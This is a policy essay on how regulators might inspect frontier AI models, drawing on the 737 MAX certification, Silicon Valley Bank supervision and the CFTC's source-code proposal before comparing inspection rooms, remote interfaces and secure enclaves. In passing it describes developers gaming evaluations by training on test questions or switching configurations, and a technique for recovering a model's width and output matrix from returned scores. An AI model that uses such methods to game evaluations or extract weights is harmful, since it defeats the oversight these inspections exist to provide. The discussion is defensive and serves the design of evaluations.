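American law lets the FAA delegate examination and testing to qualified private people. Under Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA authorises a unit inside a manufacturer to make findings on the agency's behalf, while the manufacturer pays the unit's members. In a joint guide with industry, the FAA puts full legal responsibility for compliance on the manufacturer, so delegating a check does not shift responsibility for a bad design.

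Staff numbers explain much of delegation's appeal. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of an international panel called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated unit at the time of the review. The FAA office overseeing them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. The panel noted that most aviation authorities delegate. It did not think extensive delegation compromises safety in itself, provided the regulator stays engaged, but it thought the FAA had not stayed engaged enough with the 737 MAX.

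The delegates also had divided loyalties. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. These figures come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Boeing's procedures made it even harder to speak openly, because delegates had to try to resolve concerns inside the company first and give their unit a summary of any conversation with an FAA engineer.

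### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The 737 MAX was an update of an older Boeing airliner, with larger engines mounted further forward and higher. In some manoeuvres with the nose pitched up, the new aircraft did not handle as smoothly as the rules require. To fix this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved part of the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings from that sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

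Boeing told the FAA that MCAS existed, but how it described the software is disputed. According to the House committee, Boeing employees agreed in June 2013 to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's delegates at Boeing concurred. Extra training could cost Boeing money, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX.

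Boeing replied that its employees had repeatedly mentioned MCAS by name to the FAA and expressly called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden the software from regulators and that the speed-trim description was technically accurate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review similarly found that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but that its information was scattered among documents and groups that did not talk to each other, so nobody could easily see what the system might do to the whole aircraft.

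MCAS also changed during certification. The first version worked only at high speed and could move the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. About three hours after senior managers approved the change, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot did.

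Boeing says it repeatedly told the FAA about the wider operating range, and that agency staff observed the expanded version in test flights. But Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the expansion. The FAA received only a summary of the analysis of what could go wrong, at the stage when it authorises its own test flights. The panel considered that much too late to influence the design.

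Boeing's most damaging test result on MCAS apparently never reached the FAA. In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed a response within about four seconds. The software moved the tail surface at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move 4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees, which engineers expected a pilot to overcome. After ten seconds, the redesigned version would have moved it the full 2.5 degrees allowed. Boeing repeated the 2012 result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of the FAA's delegates knew of it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them informed the agency. Boeing said that no rule required it to share the documents.

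By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans. It initially retained approval of two safety assessments covering MCAS, but delegated one in December 2016 and the other in January 2017. It rejected the second because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. The FAA issued the certificate in March 2017. None of the 88 issue papers that the FAA and Boeing had written on the aircraft specifically addressed MCAS.

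The international panel believed, in hindsight, that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Better information would not have guaranteed that, since according to the committee, FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. The agency needed an up-to-date account of what MCAS could do, the list of sensors it relied on, and one simulator result. MCAS behaved as Boeing had designed it to, so the source code would have added little to a complete and honest description.

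Problems with disclosure continued after certification. In August 2017 Boeing found that a warning for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft, although it was part of the approved design. A delegate accepted a plan to delay the fix until 2020. Boeing acknowledged the fault only after the first crash, when it had already delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert.

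### The 2020 reform and the door plug

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires manufacturers of large airliners to give the FAA safety-critical information, including the functions and failure modes of any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. They must also disclose failures they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic, and update the agency as the design changes. These rules would have required Boeing to share the ten-second result, which it had said it was not required to do.

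The Act also limits delegation. Before delegating a task that involves critical design features, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave, unless the task is routine. The FAA must approve the employees who serve as delegates, and the Act forbids their managers to interfere with their work. The FAA says a later policy lets delegates speak freely with its officials at any time.

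These reforms dealt mainly with design, and the next serious failure came from the factory. On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX minutes after take-off. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing workers had removed the panel to let others repair nearby rivets, and that somebody had put it back without its four retaining bolts. The workers had not recorded the removal, so an auditor reading the file would have seen nothing about it. An inspector looking at the panel before the cabin lining went on could have seen that the bolts were missing.

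The FAA grounded similar aircraft, capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month and put more inspectors in the factories of Boeing and its main fuselage supplier. In June 2024 Mike Whitaker, then head of the agency, told a Senate committee that its approach had been too hands-off and had focused too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections. A year later the NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers, and cited the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing factor.

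During 2025 the FAA returned some authority to Boeing. It renewed the company's delegation programme for three years from June. In September it let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft is fit to fly, for the 737 MAX and 787. Boeing and the FAA would issue them in alternate weeks, which lets the agency compare the company's checks with its own and frees inspectors to watch production. In October the FAA raised the monthly limit to 42 aircraft. The FAA thus kept delegating after both scandals, but added more direct inspection. Bank supervisors go further and keep examiners permanently inside the largest firms.

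### How far the comparison with AI holds

Aircraft certification works well because engineers largely agree on what counts as failure. They can list the ways a part might fail, rate the harm and set a maximum probability for each rating. They can also test this approach against decades of accident records. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review put the five-year worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

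Frontier models have no comparable standards. There is no agreed list of the ways a model can fail, no accepted maximum probability that it will help someone build a weapon, and no long record of accidents from which to estimate that probability. A developer may also change a model several times while an aircraft type goes through one phase of certification. Even if the standards existed, the test periods of days or weeks described earlier would be too short to support an aviation-style certificate.

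DO-178C is particularly hard to apply to weights. Its central check traces each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, but no engineer wrote an individual weight to satisfy a requirement, so an examiner has nothing to trace. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise also helps little, because a language model runs largely the same instructions whether it writes a recipe or a cyberattack. The method is better suited to the ordinary software around the model, such as filters, monitoring tools and controls on who can copy the weights.

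Aviation's numbers are less reliable than they look, though, which narrows the gap somewhat. Boeing rated one kind of MCAS failure as hazardous, which allows a probability of at most 1 in 10 million. To meet that limit, its analysis included a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant range of flight conditions, so the system itself could fail 1 time in 10,000 (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷). The panel said this was not standard industry practice. A regulator who saw only the final figure would not have known how much it depended on that assumption. An AI regulator given a single risk score for a model would have the same problem, and would need to see the assumptions and tests behind the score.

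The MAX also shows the danger of reviewing only what has changed. Certification of an updated aircraft covers the changes and the parts they affect. MCAS depended on the sensor, but the sensor fell outside that review because it had not changed and MCAS did not affect it. The panel recommended also reviewing the parts that a change depends on. An AI developer might give a tested model a new tool or access to a company's systems without changing its weights. A rule that required a new review only after further training would miss that.

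The door plug suggests another check that AI regulators could borrow, because they need to know that the model in use is the one they examined, just as the FAA confirms which version of the software is on the aircraft. A developer could compute a hash of the weights during testing and again after release. A hash is a short code that changes if any part of a file changes. The regulator could compare the two hashes without holding the weights, but someone independent would have to confirm that the developer computed them from the files it actually uses.

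Above all, the MAX shows that a right of access does little for a regulator who does not know what to ask for. The FAA could have demanded the simulator result, but it had no reason to suspect it existed. Its pilots flew with MCAS and still did not learn how badly a slow response could end. An AI regulator with white-box access could be in the same position if a developer found a dangerous ability in an internal test and left it out of the briefing. The 2020 Act offers a partial remedy, a duty to disclose certain facts without being asked. For AI, those facts might include internal tests that went badly, changes made after the regulator's last briefing, and the assumptions behind a safety claim.

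That duty relies on the developer's honesty, so the regulator also needs engineers who can notice when information is missing, and a way for the developer's staff to speak to them directly. The same applies if the regulator hands the work to private auditors. The FAA had delegates inside Boeing who knew about the ten-second test, but it did not learn about the test from them.

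## What bank and market regulators see, and where they were refused

American bank examiners can read almost anything a bank holds, and at the largest banks they work on site all year. Federal law lets an examiner of a national bank look into all of the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath without a subpoena. Market regulators have had less access. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures trading, proposed opening trading firms' source code to its staff on similar terms. It dropped the proposal after almost five years of opposition.

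### From quarterly reports to enforcement

Three federal agencies share bank supervision. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) is the central bank, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits. Every insured bank files a standard financial report each quarter, and examiners use the figures to compare similar banks and decide where to look first.

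The law also requires a full on-site examination in every supervisory cycle. A cycle lasts 12 months by default and 18 for small, sound banks. In September 2026 the agencies raised the size limit for the longer cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion in assets, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026). Examiners read loan files, board minutes and internal audits, and interview the staff who wrote them. The OCC kept the on-site examination when it dropped its own extra requirements for examining community banks, according to its *Bulletin 2025-24* (2025).

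At large banks, supervision continues between examinations. The OCC stations full-time resident examiners at the largest national banks. The Federal Reserve assigns a dedicated team to each American banking group with at least $100 billion in assets. The team meets managers regularly, sometimes every week, and reads the risk reports that the managers use. It also takes part in "horizontal" examinations, which review the same topics at several banks so that examiners can compare them.

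Examiners turn what they learn into ratings and findings. They rate each bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (CAMELS). A poor rating can stop a bank from expanding. A finding is either a "matter requiring attention" or, if urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention", and the bank has to fix it. If it doesn't, supervisors can negotiate an informal enforcement agreement, called a memorandum of understanding, and then impose public orders and fines.

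### Checking a bank's own models

A bank relies on internal models to estimate how many of its borrowers will default or how much it would lose if interest rates rose. Examiners can inspect these models but expect the bank to do most of the checking. From 2011 they used guidance known as SR 11-7, which the three agencies replaced in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

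The new guidance describes validation as a process in which the bank reviews whether the model's design and assumptions make sense, compares its outputs with actual outcomes, and keeps monitoring it as conditions change. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed.

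The agencies made the guidance explicitly unenforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor handling of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it offers AI regulators no ready-made method for validating language models. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026).

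In the guidance, the agencies accept that a bank may never see the code, data or methods behind a model it buys, because the vendor regards them as proprietary. They still expect the bank to understand how the model works, learn what data went into it, and check its outputs against real results.

The Fed also runs annual stress tests, using its own models and large banks' data to assess whether the banks could keep lending through a severe recession. It plans to publish details of the models and scenarios every year for public comment. An AI regulator could also run its own tests, but publishing them in full would be risky because developers could train their models on the questions, deliberately or by accident.

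### Confidential supervisory information

Banks tolerate this much inspection partly because very little of it becomes public. Examination reports, ratings, findings and related letters are confidential supervisory information. They belong to the agency even when the bank holds them, so a bank may not publish its own rating and can share the material only with certain people, such as its directors, staff and outside lawyers. Freedom-of-information law exempts examination reports from disclosure. A bank can also give examiners documents covered by attorney-client privilege without losing that privilege against anyone else, which removes a common reason for refusing.

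Besides protecting the bank's business, the secrecy helps prevent bank runs. News that examiners doubt a bank could make depositors withdraw their money and cause the failure the examiners were trying to prevent. The secrecy also shields supervisors from criticism. After discussing a downgrade of Silicon Valley Bank, Fed officials considered removing its chief executive, Greg Becker, from the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. They decided against it to avoid revealing confidential supervisory information, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2023). The public saw the bank's examination reports and supervisory letters only after it had failed.

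AI regulation has no close equivalent of a bank run. Publishing a finding that a developer's safeguards were weak might embarrass the company but would not usually cause the harm the finding described, though publishing instructions for getting past those safeguards could. A confidentiality rule for AI could therefore protect trade secrets and dangerous details while letting the regulator publish its overall judgment.

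### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. Its deposits grew rapidly when interest rates were very low, and it put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised SVB under authority delegated by the Fed's Board in Washington.

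The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's own April 2023 review lets readers compare what was happening at the bank with what supervisors did about it.

| Date | At the bank | Supervisors' response |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | Repeated breaches of its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk | Rated this risk satisfactory; gave advice but made no formal finding |
| May 2021 | Deposits growing very fast | Rated liquidity "Strong", the top grade |
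| November 2021 | Basic weaknesses in managing liquidity | Issued six findings, but obtained a waiver that put off new ratings until August 2022 |
| May 2022 | An ineffective risk-management programme, and weaknesses in the board and internal audit | Issued three urgent findings |
| From July 2022 | Repeated failures of its own liquidity stress tests | Called the shortfall "operational", although it broke a Fed regulation |
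| August 2022 | Weaknesses still unresolved | Made the first downgrade since 2017; still rated liquidity satisfactory |
| November 2022 | Unreliable simulations of interest-rate risk | Issued one finding and planned another downgrade |
| February 2023 | Named in a briefing to the Board for "significant safety and soundness risks" | Had not yet completed the downgrade or an enforcement agreement |

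On March 8, 2023, SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold and said it needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, the day state regulators closed it. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, but SVB failed before they delivered it.

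SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Fed reviewers blamed a "too deliberative" approach, in which supervisors kept gathering evidence while the bank got worse. San Francisco supervisors had the authority to change ratings, but in practice they sought agreement from Board staff first. Existing ratings were also hard to overturn. In November 2021 staff questioned whether it was reasonable to issue a new rating so soon, because their colleagues had rated the bank satisfactory that July. The Board's checks on its own supervisors also missed the problem, and in 2022 Board staff rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks "Strong", the highest grade.

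Supervisors also spent much of their effort on other problems. Of the 31 open findings, 13 dealt with technology, data or information security, six with liquidity and only one with interest-rate risk. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that examiners had concentrated on compliance processes and immaterial risks, and had not ranked their findings by importance. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said similarly in July 2026 that more findings do not mean better supervision. This reading is compatible with the official one, since supervisors were slow to act on the liquidity findings too.

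Supervisors' access to SVB's models did not prevent the bank's failure either. In April 2022 SVB was over its limit for interest-rate risk, and it responded by changing its model's assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits at the bank. This lowered the measured risk without changing the real risk. Supervisors formally criticised the simulations seven months later. An AI developer could lower a risk score in the same way, so developers should promptly tell the regulator when they change the method behind a score, and the regulator should ask what the old method would have shown.

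In 2026 Bowman announced findings from a new review by Starling Advisory Group, a consulting firm. Starling concluded that staff knew, or should have known, about the vulnerabilities by March 2022, and that examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to risk acting wrongly (Once, 2026, *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*). Its second set of findings, in November, was more favorable to the examiners. Starling found that they had taken substantial action, but that it hadn't worked because responsibility was divided between the Board and the Reserve Banks.

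The two reviews disagree about the role of politics. In 2023 the Fed partly blamed a 2018 law that relaxed rules for mid-sized banks, and pressure from its leadership to reduce the burden on firms. Starling rejected the law as a cause and cleared Randal Quarles, who was vice chair for supervision until October 2021. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website, senators objected that Quarles had chaired another Starling report that April. The Fed has not released Starling's full review, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning on the 2018 law. Starling's finding that supervisors saw the problem and moved too slowly is easier to accept, because Fed staff had already reached it.

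### Regulation AT and the source code of trading firms

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees American markets in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date. Trading firms increasingly left trading decisions to software that could place and cancel orders within milliseconds. Regulators became more worried about what such software might do after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share and futures prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour.

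In November 2015 the CFTC's three commissioners voted unanimously to propose *Regulation Automated Trading*, or Regulation AT. Most of the proposal dealt with risk controls, testing and registration. The controversial provision would have made each covered firm keep a repository of its source code, with a record of every material change and the reason for it (National Law Review, *CFTC Issues Sweeping Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Automated Trading*). The repository would have counted as ordinary business records, so any representative of the CFTC or the Justice Department could have inspected it on request.

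When the CFTC proposed its automated trading rules, it could already get source code, but only with a subpoena. Firms often negotiated the conditions for releasing the code and for how the agency held it, according to WilmerHale's *CFTC Proposes Regulations for Automated Trading* (2015). The proposed rules would have taken away much of their power to negotiate those conditions.

Firms objected first that the code was their most valuable property. Unlike an invoice or a record of past trades, it contains the strategy a firm uses to make money. Commissioner Christopher Giancarlo voted for the proposal but criticised this part of it. DTN's *CFTC Proposes Automated Trading Rule* (2015) quotes him as saying he was "unaware of any other industry" in which the federal government had such easy access to a firm's intellectual property and future business strategies. He overstated the case, since bank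 examiners read internal models and strategic plans without a subpoena, and the FAA can inspect the source code of flight software. But a bank's risk model is rarely what earns its profits, and a competitor would need much more than flight software to build an airliner.

The other main objection was security. Bill Harts, who ran a trade group for automated trading firms, pointed out in *A “Source” of Serious Concern* that the National Security Agency had failed to protect its own secret budget of $10.5 billion. The CFTC's entire budget was $322 million, and it wanted to be able to take code off firms' premises and show it to outside consultants. Harts represented firms with a great deal to lose, and budget size is a crude measure of security, but his point about custody of the code was still a good one.

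The CFTC proposed a compromise in November 2016 in *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016). Firms would still have had to keep their code, but staff could have obtained it only with a subpoena or a "special call" that the commissioners had approved. The proposal also limited the new registration requirement to firms that traded above a certain volume. The special call process would have stopped individual officials from requesting code on their own initiative and allowed conditions on how a firm handed it over.

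This did not satisfy Giancarlo, and the commissioners approved the new version for public comment by only 2 to 1. Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016) explained that a firm can challenge a subpoena, whereas the special call depended on the agency's own judgment. The *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* repeated his warning that the source-code requirement undid any public good the rule might achieve.

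Giancarlo became the CFTC's acting chairman in January 2017, and the proposal stalled. The agency's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) formally abandoned it, rejecting mandatory registration, detailed risk controls, and disclosure of source code without a subpoena. In December 2020 the CFTC instead adopted three broad principles for exchanges. Exchanges must have rules to prevent and limit disruption from electronic trading, apply risk controls to orders before they reach the market, and promptly tell the agency about significant disruptions.

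The source-code provision may not have been the only reason the CFTC withdrew the rule. Firms also disliked the cost of the other requirements, and control of the agency had changed. The CFTC kept its power to subpoena code, but it did not get a standing right to look at code during routine surveillance, before anything had gone wrong.

Banks also get something in return for being examined. The government insures their deposits and lends to them in emergencies, and examination has been part of that bargain for generations. Trading firms had no such support, and the CFTC was asking for their code, which was their most valuable secret, while its protections for that code were still disputed. AI developers are closer to the trading firms. A law that offered them something in return for access, such as permission to release a model or protection from conflicting state demands, might meet less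 resistance.

### Trading code compared with model weights

A competitor that obtained a trading firm's code could copy the strategy or trade against it. The firm would bear most of the harm, losing money until it changed the program. Foreign governments and criminals, as well as competitors, would want stolen model weights, and whoever had them could run the model without its outer filters, so the public would bear part of the harm. A developer also cannot end the danger by replacing the model, as a trading firm can end its losses by abandoning a strategy, because any dangerous abilities in the stolen model would remain dangerous after a better one came out.

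The CFTC had a better reason to want a copy of trading code than an AI regulator has to want a copy of a model's weights. A programmer who reads trading code can work out when it will place or cancel an order, although the outcome also depends on the code's settings and on market data. Nobody can read weights that way, and a regulator can instead run and study the model on the developer's machines.

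Weights are slightly better protected than a trading program because they are larger. A trading program may fit on a memory stick or in an email, but a model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take 2 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10⁹ = 16,000 seconds, or nearly four and a half hours, and security staff might notice a transfer of that size. Giving a regulator the file on a disk would create a second copy without that safeguard.

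These differences strengthen the objection to handing over a copy but do little to weaken the case for inspection. A statute that made weights available to any official who asked, as if they were ordinary records, would repeat the mistake of the 2015 proposal with material that is more dangerous to lose. The 2016 version is a better model, especially if the law also specified where inspection must take place and gave the developer a quick way to challenge a request.

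### What an AI regulator could borrow from bank supervision

The SVB case gives some support to keeping a dedicated team at each large developer, as some members of Congress have proposed. About eight people supervised the bank while it was growing fastest, and their scheduled hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020. A new team of 20, with more time for the work, took over during 2021 and quickly found six liquidity weaknesses that the smaller team had missed. The bank's liquidity had just received the top rating. Stricter standards had begun to apply by then, but staff concluded that the weaknesses were basic and unrelated to them.

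That team arrived late because the Fed tied close supervision to a bank's size, and the Fed's leaders did not want examiners to apply large-bank standards early. SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, yet its first stress test under the stricter rules was not due until 2024. AI developers can improve their models much faster than a bank can grow, so a threshold for closer inspection would have to take effect as soon as a developer crossed it, or preferably when the developer expected to cross it.

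Examiners who spend years inside one company may start to see things its way, a problem usually called capture. Capture is harder to document than delay. Fed reviewers found no unethical behaviour by SVB's supervisors, and although SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the San Francisco Reserve Bank's board, Reserve Bank directors do not take part in supervision. Better evidence comes from New York, where a Goldman Sachs employee who had recently left the Federal Reserve Bank of New York obtained confidential documents from a former colleague there. Goldman paid $50 million to the state's regulator in 2015 and $36.3 million to the Fed in 2016.

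Examiners can also come under pressure from their own agency's leaders. In February 2026 Democratic senators asked Bowman about a newspaper report that she might have pressured or removed examiners after bank executives complained, according to MLex's *US Senator Warren asks Fed's Bowman if she pressured examiners* (2026). This remains an allegation, but an AI regulator would be exposed to the same kind of complaint. Its examiners would also work in a small job market, where their next employer might well be the company they are examining. Bank agencies rotate their lead examiners, and federal law makes senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised. An AI regulator could adopt both rules, although the waiting period would make it harder to recruit experts.

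AI regulation can also copy the rules on confidential supervisory information, which bar officials from disclosing what they learn and penalize those who do. These rules do not stop hackers, who broke into the OCC's email system in a breach disclosed in 2025. Agencies therefore have reason to keep weights out of their own files even if every official obeys the law.

Slow escalation is the harder problem, because SVB's supervisors had every power they needed but its examiners found it safer to wait than to act. The Fed now requires examination teams to report each month to its supervision leaders on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. An AI regulator could go further and set a deadline for fixing each serious finding. If the developer missed the deadline, a restriction on the model's use would take effect automatically unless a named official gave written reasons for waiting.

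## How a regulator can inspect a model without taking it away

An examiner can study a model's internals while the developer keeps control of the weights. The four main ways to do this are working in a secure room at the developer, sending approved operations to the model over a network, running tests inside a secure enclave, and asking for a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. These methods differ in how deeply the examiner can look and how much each side must trust the other.

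Developers and examiners each have reasons to distrust the other. A developer that sees the tests can prepare for them by training the model on the questions or by running a more cautious configuration while examiners are connected. It can also spoil the tests by accident if the questions stay in its logs and later end up in training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. An examiner can take more than the tests require. Charnock and colleagues mention evaluators who use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack, leak ways around its filters, or unintentionally carry know-how from one developer to the next.

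### An inspection room at the developer

In an inspection room, the developer loads the model onto isolated computers on its own premises, and the examiners bring their tests and analysis tools. They can run any white-box operation and change their plans as they learn more. They can take away notes and results after a security officer checks them, but not the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "clean room" for such an isolated environment, and "clean team" for staff who may see confidential information but take no part in competitive decisions. A regulator could insist on a clean team so that the employees who help the examiners are not also training the next model.

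Other industries already use most of the necessary controls. Charnock and colleagues list escorts, accounts that expire automatically, access only to the files a person needs, and a ban on wireless connections for outside devices. Casper and colleagues argue that such measures could make examiners no riskier than the developer's own employees. Employees may even pose a greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from each other.

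These controls protect the developer better than they protect the regulator. A log that proves an examiner copied no weights can also show the developer every test question. To prevent this, the regulator can forbid the developer from recording the tests, as the European Commission can under EU rules, or the two sides can agree to log the type and size of each operation but not its content. The developer also chooses which weights to load, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether they belong to the model it plans to release.

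The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, shows how inspectors can enter a site without learning its business secrets. Any member country can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site in another, and the inspected country can negotiate "managed access". The country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists. It may also ask inspectors to pick some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it withholds full access to anything, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that what it withheld is unrelated to the suspected violation.

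That last duty would suit AI well. A developer could keep examiners away from the code that makes its training cheap, as long as it found another way to answer their question. Limiting results to yes or no would be harder with AI. Chemical inspectors can test a sample for a listed chemical, but AI examiners often don't know in advance what they are looking for, and a bare "no" gives them nothing to follow up. No country requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so the full procedure has been tested only in practice runs.

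### A remote interface for approved operations

With a remote interface, examiners send instructions and the developer's servers carry them out. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which examiners first get complete access to a mock model that has the same structure as the real one but contains no secrets. They write and debug their program on the mock, then submit it to run on the real model. For example, a program might feed the model 2,000 prompts, record the activations at one layer, train a classifier on them, and return only the classifier's accuracy.

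Returning the accuracy is safer than returning the activations, partly because activations take up so much space. Suppose a model has 100 layers and produces 10,000 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes a number. Each token then produces 100 × 10,000 × 2 = 2 million bytes, so the activations for a million tokens would fill two terabytes, as much as the weights of a model with a trillion parameters. If examiners routinely downloaded that much, security staff could no longer spot stolen weights by the size of the transfer.

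Even small outputs can reveal a developer's secrets. In its final step, a language model multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a matrix to get a score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. V is usually much larger than h, but every list of scores lies in a space of at most h dimensions. An examiner who collects more than h complete lists can usually find h, the model's width, by counting how many of them are linearly independent. The same lists also reveal the final matrix, up to a change of coordinates. Researchers did this to commercial OpenAI models in 2024, and Charnock and colleagues cite the work as a risk of grey-box access. A developer can guard against this by returning only the scores an examiner needs or by adding a little noise.

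*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, proposes a standard interface of this kind, which exposes internal signals but not raw parameters and controls what information leaves the system. Examiners would then not have to rewrite their tools for each developer. There would still be disputes over which requests might reveal the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process in which a developer can object to a request but someone else decides, because a developer with the final say could refuse any test it expected to fail.

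When an examiner tests a model through an ordinary remote interface, the developer can read everything the examiner sends. Hiding the tests from the developer and the weights from the examiner takes special hardware.

### A secure enclave

Trask and colleagues explain how a chip with an enclave hides data even from the machine's owner. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip makes a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it, so a cloud company that inspected the memory would see only scrambled data.

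Attestation lets users check what the enclave will do with their data, which encryption alone does not show. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next before handing over control. The chip signs the list of hashes along with a random number the user has just supplied, so that nobody can pass off an old list as new. Users compare these hashes with those of the software they expect, and send confidential data only if they match. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, users can compute the expected hashes themselves.

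Attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is harmless. The developer and the examiner therefore both have to approve the code, but each may want to keep parts of its code secret. Trask and colleagues let each side hide some parts, and the software checks that these parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for this kind of inspection, tried it with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the test in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. It was deliberately small, with the old public model GPT-2 standing in for Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset standing in for the institute's secret data. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the test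 and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that. People spent the rest writing, reading and approving code.

In August 2026, Google announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The prompts came from the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google could not see the prompts or the responses.

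The hardware worked, but the arrangement required the evaluators to trust Google more than a regulator should. Google's engineers could not remove all proprietary code from the model's software in time, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues argue that enclaves are secure because a cloud company would have to collude with the chip manufacturer to break them. That argument is weaker when the cloud company is also the developer under examination. A regulator would want to verify the report independently and, preferably, use a cloud the developer does not own.

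The evaluators also had only black-box access. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tested white-box tools inside an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave. The model was GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters and ran on eight GPUs. The enclave slowed ordinary use by 6.7% and use with tools that read activations by 33.4%.

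Those figures compare the same work with and without the enclave's protection, so they leave out the slowdown from the tools. To read activations, the software has to turn off a shortcut that lets the GPU replay a recorded sequence of operations. For another model, McCann-Sayles and Verma report that ordinary use without protection took 0.445 seconds and protected use with the tools took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long. Most of that slowdown would also occur in an inspection room. It is acceptable for an inspection, which needs far less computing than serving millions of customers.

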